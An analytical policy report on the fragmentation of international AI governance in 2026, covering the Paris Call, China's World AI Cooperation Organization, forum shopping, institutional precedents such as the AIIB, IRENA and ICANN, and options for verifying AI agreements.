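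The Paris Call is a new arrangement that overlaps with several others, but its signatories wrote it to add to them. They cite the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting and a UN Security Council session in September as foundations, and they promise to build on existing frameworks. If France was dissatisfied with an existing institution, it was most likely the G7. The G7's ministers had overseen a new version of the Hiroshima reporting framework in May, but the leaders' texts at Évian did not mention it. France, as host, may have been unable to get the subject into those texts and looked for another way. This is an inference from the timing, and Macron may simply have wanted a success at the Paris Peace Forum, which opened the same day.

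Britain did not sign. It wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency that year, and the G20 includes both the United States and China. This is probably the clearest example of choosing a forum for its expected results, though Britain may expect only wider membership and a more prominent role for itself. Much of what looks like strategic forum shopping may come from governments wanting to chair the discussion. Britain in 2023, France in 2025 and 2026, India in 2026 and China at WAICO and APEC all raised the subject at meetings they were hosting.

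### Companies

Companies that used to give evidence to international bodies now take part in their discussions. At Évian, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce had a working lunch with G7 leaders. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July, includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Qualcomm alongside heads of state. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so companies make no commitment on frontier safety by joining.

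AI companies are selective about the commitments they sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten companies that signed the Call: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and ways to shut their models down. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had been at Évian and Google has a seat on the ITU's commission. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions but did not sign for the United States.

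There is no public explanation for the two refusals. Google and Meta might object to the commitments, prefer to follow Washington's lead or see little value in another declaration. It is also hard to infer much from the signatures, because a company gives up little by promising outside testing if it can decide that the testing is inappropriate. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Floridi expects a fragmented field to favour companies that want minimal regulation, because they face many frameworks and must obey none of them. The Paris Call is consistent with this, but so far the companies are mostly choosing among voluntary promises. Forum shopping in the stricter sense would mean choosing a lenient evaluator or regulator whose approval was accepted elsewhere.

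### Countries on several sides

Memberships overlap more than talk of two blocs would suggest.

| Country | With the United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| India | San Francisco Declaration | BRICS statement; host of the 2026 summit; guest at Évian |
| United Arab Emirates | San Francisco Declaration | BRICS statement |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica | Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declaration; AI for Good Commission |
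| Singapore | San Francisco Declaration; the Network | AI for Good Commission |
| Netherlands | Pax Silica | Paris Call; EU law |
| Kenya | The Network | Guest at Évian |

Kazakhstan and Kenya have also reportedly signed the WAICO agreement. If so, Kazakhstan belongs to each rival's main new organisation, and Kenya belongs to both the Western-led group of evaluators and the Chinese-led WAICO.

This could be forum shopping over a particular question, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. It could also be hedging, where governments keep ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Or it may just be ordinary diplomacy, in which governments join most things that are open to them and require little.

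Kazakhstan's record looks most like hedging. Pax Silica offers a mineral exporter better access to Western buyers and technology, while the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation offers investment and shared infrastructure from its neighbours. The texts do not conflict. Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding, and much of the cooperation in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's declaration is voluntary. Because joining both requires little commitment, it is difficult to tell whether Kazakhstan is hedging deliberately or joining as a matter of routine, and it has not published its reasoning.

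Ordinary diplomacy is probably enough to explain Kenya's case. The Network does technical work on testing, while WAICO advertises help with AI capacity, which governments ranked first in the UN consultations. A country can want both, and neither replaces the other. It would be forum shopping only if the two bodies offered competing answers to the same question.

India has been more selective. It endorsed the BRICS statement in July 2025 and the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, but the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's AI declaration names nine states and leaves out India, which is also a member. India's disputes with China and Pakistan may explain its absence better than any view about AI does. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls states like India, Singapore and South Korea swing states. They delay, align with different powers on different points and offer themselves as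 go-betweens, which gives them some influence over the eventual rules. The paper's case studies of three countries can show that governments use these tactics, but not how much influence they gain.

The overlap lowers the risk of conflictive fragmentation, but mainly among middle powers. The United States has not joined WAICO, and China has not joined Pax Silica. Several people at the Brookings forum worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would encourage everyone to think in terms of two camps.

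Double membership will also be harder to sustain once the obligations conflict. If Pax Silica required its partners to keep Chinese components or models out of protected supply chains, Kazakhstan could not easily accept them from China. The San Francisco Declaration may be an early sign of that pressure. None of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June, including Kazakhstan, the EU and the Netherlands, signed it in November. They may have declined, or Washington may have wanted a smaller group.

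## Is the World AI Cooperation Organization a rival body?

WAICO is a parallel institution because its tasks overlap with those of older bodies and it gives China a leading role that China lacks in most of them. It is harder to call WAICO a rival, because a rival would have rules that conflict with an older body's rules or significantly change them. In November 2026 China was still setting up WAICO, so there is little to compare yet except a founding agreement, a list of members and many speeches.

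### From a statement to an organisation

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of these principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: respecting national sovereignty in the use of AI, and developing AI as a global public good, under the UN, to narrow the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't.

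The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026). Premier Li Qiang announced it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a thirteen-point action plan. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

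Xi promoted the idea again at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. By June 2026, Chinese officials said preparations were accelerating, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, five of them at a group meeting described in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

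China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Xinhua's report of his remarks, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), does not name the members, and SESEC's list has only 37.

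According to SESEC, WAICO had not settled its leadership after the second round of signatures. The activities announced so far are mostly China's own, and China could carry them out without WAICO. Xi promised training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI system for weather warnings. At the July conference, China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including security governance.

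### What the agreement provides

The agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, open to any state. According to the summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement also commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter.

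A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. It can also admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, so the United States or the ITU could attend without joining.

The agreement also covers decision procedures, but the ministry and Xinhua did not describe these in their accounts of the signing. China could be outvoted if each country has one vote, while a veto or weighted votes would make WAICO much more clearly a Chinese institution. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. She was one of three experts who gave separate views in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026).

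Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) sets out the work in order of priority:

1. **Capacity-building**, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy.
2. **Matching supply with demand**, meaning that countries with AI technology would be put in touch with countries that want it. This includes industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects.
3. **Support for the UN**, including its Global Digital Compact (a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation) and its development goals.

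The guidelines that Ma promised as the first task are not on this list. They may have moved into the organisation's general functions. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards as a main function, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open source. But the emphasis has noticeably changed, perhaps because countries find it easier to sign up to training than to a set of rules.

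The agreement's safety aims include mitigating risks and promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. The published summaries give no further detail on safety and do not mention testing frontier models, warning other governments of incidents or checking whether members keep their promises. According to Xinhua, joining will not affect members' cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development.

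That reassurance makes strict safety duties unlikely in the near future, though the word "unnecessary" leaves some room for them. The Council can create working groups, so it could start one on testing or incidents. It would then need members willing to share information about their models, which in practice mostly means China.

Chinese officials also use "safety" more broadly than the Network's evaluators do. Blablová notes that WAICO presents AI safety and governance largely as a matter of spreading capabilities to countries that lack them, to prevent a "new historical injustice". Giving a country access to AI addresses a serious problem, but it doesn't establish whether the model it receives is safe.

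### Who signed

SESEC's list divides the 37 signatories as follows, with Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
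| Latin America and Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list includes all nine states behind the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's 2025 declaration on AI, but no G7 country or EU member. India, which stayed out of that declaration, is also absent from the list, as are Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population and territory, but China and Russia account for much of this.

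SESEC points out that most of the members have limited technical capabilities. China is probably the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier. If WAICO took up frontier safety, most of its members would participate as users of AI, with no leading developers of their own to regulate.

The list also contradicts a remark made at the Brookings forum on 23 July. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers thought few senior figures had signed, mostly from big emerging economies, and saw "no Western and few African participants". Ten of the 29 countries that had signed by then were African, as are 13 of the current 37. The signatories also include Laos and Lesotho, which are not large emerging economies.

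The speakers may have been referring to the participants' rank. The foreign ministry's account lists five foreign signatories, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, but no Africans. That would make the remark about Africa more defensible, though a turnout of three deputy prime ministers is not negligible.

### Does WAICO fill an empty position?

Guey and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to compare WAICO with other bodies, a month before anyone signed the agreement. They scored WAICO +2.0 and the Network −1.0 on a scale of orientation, where a positive score means a body leans towards sovereignty and development. They also scored each of their fifteen cases for breadth of membership, from 0 for a club to 1 for a body open to every state.

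When Guey and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other, only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The Western-led bodies mostly admit countries that share certain values. The UN's bodies admit every country but tie their work to human rights, and the BRICS and African Union texts have WAICO's priorities but not its universal membership. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO is designed for a position that no existing organisation holds, and that this best explains why China is creating it.

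Guey and colleagues' choice of cases gives some reason for doubt. They picked fifteen prominent cases from more than a hundred institutions to represent four blocs (Western, universal, regional and China-led), and a sample chosen that way is likely to show blocs. Many of the fifteen are texts rather than organisations, such as the EU's AI Act and the BRICS statement, so the claim about existing organisations depends on a handful of cases.

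The ITU is the most awkward omission. It admits nearly every country without a test of values, and narrowing the digital divide is central to its work. The paper replies that the ITU is a technical agency inside the UN system, whereas its claim concerns general-purpose organisations for governing AI. The distinction is fair, but it makes the empty position rather narrow. WAICO's actual priorities, such as training and access to technology, are also closer to a technical agency's work than to general rule-making.

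The formula is biased toward positive scores because it adds three scores and subtracts two, so a text with full marks on all five principles gets 3 − 2 = +1. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI has universal membership and scores +1.0, which puts it on the same side of zero as WAICO. The corner is empty only if its boundary lies to the right of UNESCO.

One way to remove the tilt is to average each side before subtracting:

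orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness)/3 − (rights + safety)/2

Marks are given in half-point steps, so WAICO's original +2 must have come from 3 − 1, 2.5 − 0.5 or 2 − 0. Under the new formula, these give 0.50, 0.58 and 0.67. UNESCO's +1 could have come from five combinations, which give between 0 and 0.33. WAICO stays ahead of UNESCO with any of these combinations, so its lead does not depend on the tilt.

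The timing of the study is a bigger problem. Guey and colleagues had to score WAICO from its proposal, while they scored several of the others from negotiated legal texts. A founding speech can include every goal without having to choose among them. If the finished agreement deserves a higher mark for safety, WAICO's score could fall by up to one point, to +1. WAICO would then have the same position as UNESCO on both axes, and the claim that it fills an empty position would be wrong. A fall that large is unlikely, because the 2025 action plan already listed safety among its principles. Either way, the contrast with the Network would remain.

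The agreement has certainly made another of the study's scores out of date. The study scored each case out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO got one, the joint lowest score. On paper it would now get about four, more than the Network's three, although the Network already does joint technical work and WAICO has hardly begun.

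### How the study's predictions turned out

Guey and colleagues listed three expectations by which others could judge their reading.

As predicted, the organization's members are mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. Exceptions include Brunei, which is oil-rich, and Kenya, which belongs to the Network.

They also expected WAICO to set no political or values-based conditions for membership, and published accounts of the agreement support this. It was a safe prediction, though, since Ma had promised open membership a year earlier.

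The last expectation was that few WAICO members would belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched in 2020 whose founders committed to human rights and shared democratic values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had joined that partnership before they signed the WAICO agreement, so they evidently saw no contradiction in joining both. Three of 37 is a small overlap, so the expectation roughly holds, although it had no stated threshold for "little".

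None of this strongly supports the larger claim that a second pole is forming in AI governance. The prediction was based on reports that had already shown which regions the invited countries came from. A plain capacity-building programme would also have attracted developing countries, imposed no political test and left out most rich democracies. A better test would be whether members start to vote together or adopt common rules that differ from those used elsewhere.

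### Rival, display or caucus

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression advocacy group, most clearly states the view that WAICO is a rival. Writing for CEIAS, Caster sees it as one of several parallel institutions through which Beijing promotes state control of information over human rights. Caster doesn't expect WAICO to replace existing forums or think it needs to. It could make Chinese approaches seem normal by training officials, setting technical standards and bringing governments together. Members could then argue for those approaches in more influential bodies.

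The agreement gives Caster's scenario some support, because WAICO has a standards function and puts training first. Developing countries used a similar method over patents after TRIPS. But the scenario is still hypothetical, since no WAICO standard has yet appeared in another body, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective for now.

At the Brookings forum, by contrast, some speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The published summaries mostly support this view, since they contain aims and priorities but no specific duties for members. China's quick ratification is slight evidence against it. The evidence would be stronger if other governments had also ratified quickly, because a host country has obvious reasons to ratify its own organisation.

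Blablová takes a similar but more specific view. On the evidence so far, WAICO looks to her like a way to group together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. Its membership fits this view because it includes so many of China's existing partners, and the activities Xi announced fit it too. SESEC makes a related comparison between WAICO and the Belt and Road Initiative.

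Chinese officials describe WAICO as a support for the UN. The text's references to the Charter fit that description, and so does the attendance of UN Secretary-General António Guterres at the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. That polite remark concerns WAICO's origins and leaves open what Guterres thinks it should do. He added that AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies and that every nation needed a seat at the table. The UN's Global Dialogue meets that standard better than WAICO, which has 38 founding members.

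The official case for WAICO has the same difficulty. *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. The complaint about representation is justified for the G7 and the Network, but much less so for the UN. A new organisation adds to the fragmentation unless older bodies hand over some of their work. WAICO could still complement the UN by supplying the training and technology that governments asked for in the UN's consultations.

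At least one member wants WAICO to have more than a modest supporting role. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that it could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI.

Guey and colleagues call WAICO competitive regime creation, but after comparing its possible roles, they conclude that it fits best as a place for developing countries to agree on a common position before taking it to larger forums. Blablová likewise expects it to give China a standing group of supporters at the UN, and Caster's argument depends on much the same expectation. Their agreement on what WAICO is for carries some weight because they disagree about whether that role would be welcome. Such a caucus would have some influence, but it would be limited because the founding members make up less than a fifth of the UN and some will want to protect their ties to Washington.

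WAICO could also affect safety through the models its members adopt, even if it makes no rules. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis and the third CEIAS contributor, thinks China wants its freely downloadable models to become the global default. WAICO's plan to match suppliers with users would help China achieve this. Blablová adds that American policy on foreign access to frontier models has changed so often that China may look like the steadier supplier.

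Governments that build services on Chinese models will depend on whatever testing the developers did. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. WAICO could therefore improve safety if it pressed developers to test more rigorously. It would become a rival in the stricter sense if either its members or the Network's began to accept test results that the other group rejected.

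## How far does the development-finance precedent carry over to AI?

The World Bank has many competitors, while the IMF has few. In *Renegotiating the World Order*, Lipscy explains such differences by comparing international institutions to firms. Just as competition forces firms to attend to price and quality, it forces institutions to attend to their members, because dissatisfied members can credibly threaten to leave.

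In Lipscy's theory, how much competition an institution faces depends on its task. Some tasks have strong network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable as more people use it. *Can the Liberal Order be Sustained?* gives language as an example. Tasks also differ in their barriers to entry, or how hard it is to found a body that can do the job. Where network effects are weak and entry is easy, rivals appear and the existing institution has to adjust, but strong network effects and high barriers tend to leave one institution that can resist change for a long time.

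### Development lending and financial rescue

Almost any donor can finance a road, and the road is just as useful if a different donor pays for the next one. Financial rescue is harder to divide among lenders, because the lender has to monitor financial institutions around the world, provide a lot of money at short notice and give governments political cover for unpopular conditions. Lipscy thinks these are good reasons to have a single universal institution. The governments that set up reserve pools as alternatives to the IMF still require an IMF programme for their largest loans, which supports this view.

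*Explaining Institutional Change* (Lipscy, 2015) tested the theory on the IMF and the World Bank because they have so much else in common. In the early 1980s, Japan asked both for more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition of its ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money. Japan got what it wanted much sooner at the World Bank than at the IMF.

China's experience fits less well. Vestergaard and Wade studied the World Bank's attempts since 2008 to reform its shareholding and found that China, India and Indonesia still have far fewer votes than the size of their economies would justify. The AIIB's arrival did not fix this. If the World Bank responded at all, it courted borrowers and perhaps rated their projects more generously. Competition seems to change the services an institution offers more easily than it changes who controls the institution, at least when a powerful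 member can veto reform.

### Where AI tasks fit

Lipscy's cases do not include AI, so the placements below are judgements.

| Task | Network effects | Barrier to entry | Likely pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Weak | Low | Many providers |
| Testing a model | Weak | Moderate; high if the developer refuses access | Several testers |
| Recognising one another's tests | Strong | Low on paper | Pressure towards one standard |
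| Verifying a commitment between rivals | Strong | High | One body or none |
| Warning of incidents | Strong | Low | Many channels, with pressure to link them |

Capacity-building most closely resembles development lending. A Kenyan official who takes a Chinese course on AI loses nothing if a colleague takes an American one. Founding an organisation to run such courses is also fairly cheap. SESEC notes that China already had a World Data Organization in Beijing when it founded WAICO.

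Splitting an incident-warning network into two closed ones prevents some countries from warning one another, whereas splitting 100 trainees between two courses causes no such loss. If 100 countries share a single network, it connects 4,950 pairs of countries. Two closed networks of 50 connect only 2,450, about half as many. But if a few countries belong to both networks and pass warnings on, they can restore most of the connections, though with some delay.

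Counting pairs also treats every country as equally important, which would be a mistake for verification. A body with 190 members could not verify a commitment between the United States and China if one of the two stayed out. The theory mainly explains why existing institutions survive, so it is less helpful for frontier AI, which has no established inspection agency like the one for nuclear inspection. High barriers protect an existing institution, but where there is none, they may prevent anyone from founding one.

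Countries also have a motive to build their own arrangements when an existing body excludes them from its benefits. Anyone can use a published testing method, so a country has little reason to found a rival just to obtain one, but a confidential warning or early access to a model helps only those who receive it.

Competition may matter most in technical standards for AI agents. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, reports that China released an initiative on trust and interoperability between agents at its July conference in Shanghai. Agents are more useful when they can communicate with many others, so a standard that spreads early could be hard to replace. It might also determine whether anyone can tell who controls an agent. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls China's approach "selective shaping",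 meaning that it concentrates on areas where it has an advantage, such as standards and training.

### The AIIB and WAICO compared

| | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Main grievance | Too few votes for China in older institutions; slow lending | Developing countries' lack of AI technology and of influence over its rules |
| Incumbent | World Bank and Asian Development Bank | No strong incumbent in AI safety |
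| What members receive | Loans and a share of the votes | Training, cooperation and introductions to suppliers |
| Capital | $100 billion, a fifth of it in cash | No published budget |
| Voting | Mostly by shareholding; China can block major decisions | Not in the official summaries |
| Western members | Britain, Germany, France and Italy among the founders | No G7 or EU country |
| Use of incumbents' standards | Largely copied them on paper | No standards yet |
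| Links with older bodies | Joint projects and loan guarantees | Stated support for the UN; observers allowed |

The lack of a strong incumbent weakens the precedent more than any other difference. The World Bank had borrowers to lose, so it had a reason to respond to the AIIB. China and most other WAICO members never belonged to the Network, so WAICO's creation takes almost nothing from it. The Network also mostly does joint technical work, so it has few rules for WAICO to contest in Morse and Keohane's sense. Guey and colleagues call WAICO competitive regime creation, which is easier to defend if they mean a challenge to Western-led AI bodies in general. The lack of a strong incumbent also leaves room for any body that does useful safety work, including WAICO, to become one.

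China's grievance with the World Bank was about votes, and the Bank could in principle have given it more. The Network cannot offer a comparable concession to countries that want computing power and skills, but the United States can. India's World reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. More reliable access to American models would probably reduce WAICO's appeal more than any reform of a safety body.

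China's most specific offer so far is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Even if WAICO's other 37 founding members took all of them, each would get only about 27 a year. Benefits this small give a government little reason to stay in the organisation or accept strict rules in return. If Faude and Parizek's signalling theory is right, an organisation that costs China so little is also weaker evidence of its determination than an expensive one would be.

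**Voting.** Development banks can tie votes to the shares that members buy, but WAICO has announced no shares. If each country gets one vote, China may pay most of the costs and still be outvoted. The United States had this problem at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Lipscy describes how the United States demanded that major decisions have the support of the largest contributors, then withdrew in 1984 when the demand was not met. UNESCO did not seriously reform until 1999. China could avoid this problem by keeping a veto over WAICO's decisions, but a veto would make the organisation less attractive to countries that want an equal say.

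Britain and other American allies joined the AIIB partly to influence it. They also had votes in the older banks, so they had reason to keep the new bank and the old ones compatible. WAICO has a few members with ties to Western-led AI bodies, such as Kenya, but none with comparable weight. India, which belongs to the AIIB, is the only founding BRICS member outside WAICO. Whether Western governments are hostile to WAICO or simply see no benefit in joining, they cannot moderate it from inside.

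*Is the AIIB a Challenger or Harmonizer?* (Wang 2019) attributes the AIIB's conventional standards partly to its early need to finance projects with the World Bank and other lenders, and partly to its wish to be widely accepted. WAICO can run a training course without the Network, so it has less reason to adopt the Network's methods. *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein 2018) explains that the AIIB took its basic structure of governors, directors and a president from older banks. Frontier safety has no equally settled model for WAICO to copy.

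*China and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Kirk, 2019) notes that President Xi presented the AIIB from the start as a complement to existing lenders. Chinese officials now describe WAICO's relationship with the UN in similar terms. Joint projects later partly bore out the AIIB's promise, because its staff and those of its partner bank had to agree on how to assess them. A training programme run jointly with the ITU would test WAICO's promise in a comparable way.

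Huang (2015), in *Demystifying the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, predicted before the bank opened that it would complement the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. This was mostly right, which is a reason not to assume that every Chinese-led institution will become a rival. But the bank had just published a founding list that included many American allies. WAICO's list does not, so it gives less reason to expect the same outcome.

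### Renewable energy

IRENA, the renewable-energy agency that Germany and its partners set up beside the International Energy Agency (IEA), is a more hopeful precedent. Van de Graaf (2013), in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, describes IRENA as a hedge, a way for its founders to seek more energy options without abandoning the IEA. Van de Graaf also suggests that reforming an institution can be harder than creating one, which is plausible when the institution's existing supporters have to approve the reform.

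The IEA accepts only members of the OECD, while IRENA is open to all UN members. The Network and WAICO differ in much the same way. If AI followed the energy precedent, WAICO would specialise in access and training, and Western governments would eventually join it while keeping their own group of evaluators. The older bodies would also pay more attention to developing countries. The United States joined IRENA after first resisting it, so early opposition may not last.

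IRENA's effect on the IEA is less clear. Some scholars describe IRENA's creation as a useful shock, but Overland and Reischl (2020) found little systematic research on its standing relative to the IEA and other energy organisations. The IEA now does much more work on renewables and cooperates with IRENA, but the falling cost of solar and wind power might have pushed it towards renewables anyway.

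The precedent also carries over poorly because AI raises greater security concerns. Germany, Denmark and Spain were members of the IEA and allies of the United States, so they could build a second energy agency without raising many security fears. China, by contrast, is outside the Network and is the main American rival in AI. Governments can exchange most data on solar panels without revealing military secrets, whereas testing a frontier model may show how to carry out a cyberattack. The energy case is therefore a better guide to WAICO's training work than to cooperation on dangerous capabilities.

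### Internet governance

Internet governance is a case of attempted regime shifting, in which dissatisfied governments tried to move authority to an existing body. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit founded in California in 1998, coordinates the internet's domain names and originally did so under a contract with the US government. Many other governments wanted a larger role for the ITU, where each country has one vote.

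UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan complained in 2005 that developing countries felt left out of internet governance. In a passage Lipscy quotes, Annan said many people wanted the United States to share its authority over some of the internet's core resources. The dispute peaked at a 2012 ITU conference in Dubai, where 89 of the 144 countries with voting rights signed a revised telecommunications treaty. The United States, Britain and others refused, partly because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet.

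The dissatisfied governments had enough votes to adopt the treaty, but it did not change who ran the domain-name system. A web address has to lead to the same place from every country, so network effects are very strong. A rival system could assign the same name to a different website, and its users would have trouble reaching everyone on the existing network.

In 2016 the US government ended its contract with ICANN. It passed oversight to the companies, technical experts, civil-society groups and governments that take part in ICANN, rather than to the ITU. This is roughly what Lipscy's theory predicts. ICANN, the incumbent, kept its central role and changed slowly, on terms its main supporter could accept.

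For AI, the internet precedent suggests that a majority at the UN may achieve little if others control what everyone needs. The closest equivalent is American control over many advanced chips and frontier models. But AI has no single system that every model must join to work. A government can use a Chinese model while its neighbour uses an American one. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, showing that use of Chinese models there exceeded use of American ones by 78% in the last week of June 2026. Although this is only one marketplace, users do have a choice between them. The internet case would be a better guide if most countries came to require the same safety certificate or if all AI agents depended on one identity system.

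ICANN has survived, but not everyone accepts private control of the internet. Farrell and Newman (2022) argue in *The Janus Face of the Liberal International Information Order* that openness and private governance of online information undermined the political conditions they needed to last. Liberal democracies themselves increasingly contest these arrangements. Something similar could happen in AI, where companies control the models and decide much of what evaluators can see, and the next serious challenge to the Network's way of working might come from one of its own members.

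### Signs of which path AI is taking

AI governance could settle into a division of labour between different bodies or turn into open rivalry. Both sides' forums could also become irrelevant if governments and companies make the important decisions elsewhere. The table lists signs that would help tell these outcomes apart.

| Where to look | Division of labour | Open rivalry | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
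| WAICO's work | Funded training, partly run with UN agencies | A scheme for approving models that contradicts the Network's methods | Conferences with no budget or staff to follow them up |
| Membership | Network members join WAICO or attend as observers | Washington or Beijing makes partners choose | Most signatories never ratify |
| Evaluation | Both groups use compatible methods | Each group's members reject the other's results | Companies and regulators ignore both |
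| UN negotiations | WAICO members take different sides on different questions | WAICO members repeatedly vote together against the Network's members | Governments adopt texts and do nothing about them |
| Serious incidents | Officials pass warnings between forums | Governments withhold warnings from the other side | Officials deal directly with companies and one another |

In AI, the outcome may differ by task. At present, capacity-building looks closest to a division of labour, while both sides' frontier-safety forums look closer to irrelevant because they cannot require developers to do much. Agent standards and test results carry the greatest risk of rivalry because network effects could make an early split hard to reverse.

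Another ten signatures would be weak evidence that members value WAICO while joining requires so little. A budget with contributions from several countries would be better evidence. A jointly run programme would matter more than a single Western observer. Developing countries often voted together at the UN long before WAICO existed, so the test is whether its members vote together more often than they did before joining.

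It is too early to treat WAICO's lack of a budget as failure. The AIIB opened in January 2016, about 27 months after Xi proposed it in October 2013. At the same pace, WAICO would begin operating around October 2027.

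## What does fragmentation do to verification?

No international AI forum, including WAICO, can inspect a data centre or demand a developer's records, so there is no working verification system today. The split between forums could make one harder to build, and how much harder depends on what governments want to check.

Governments currently depend heavily on what companies tell them. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the developers set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them. Apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

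### What governments would have to check

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need a way to establish where advanced chips are, how much computing a training run used, and whether the developer tested the resulting model.

Verification proposals usually start with chips because they are physical objects. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Treaty proposals often use the amount of computing as a trigger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. If the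 existing Network took on that role, China would not belong to the body overseeing audits of its companies.

The UN's Scientific Advisory Board added testing to the list in a brief described in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. A verifier would need to confirm that a particular test ran on a particular model. The test's quality is a matter for evaluation standards.

The main political difficulty is that evidence of compliance can also reveal military or commercial secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make promises credible without exposing such secrets. Technology has widened the political options before, as when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible.

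### Which methods are ready?

The judgements below mostly follow Harack and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Who bought chips and where they should be | Companies and customs offices hold partial records |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now if the host agrees, but a security risk for the host |
| Attestation by existing chips | What code ran, and on what data | Some leading chips have the features; researchers still need to test them against expert attackers |
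| New features inside chips | Similar, with more detail | Several years away |
| Monitoring devices on data-centre networks | What data passed between machines | Perhaps several months to design and build; cost at scale unknown |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Undeclared work or false records | Quick to arrange, but too unreliable to use alone |
| National intelligence | Large sites, power supplies and purchases | Possible now, but rarely shows what a computer calculated |

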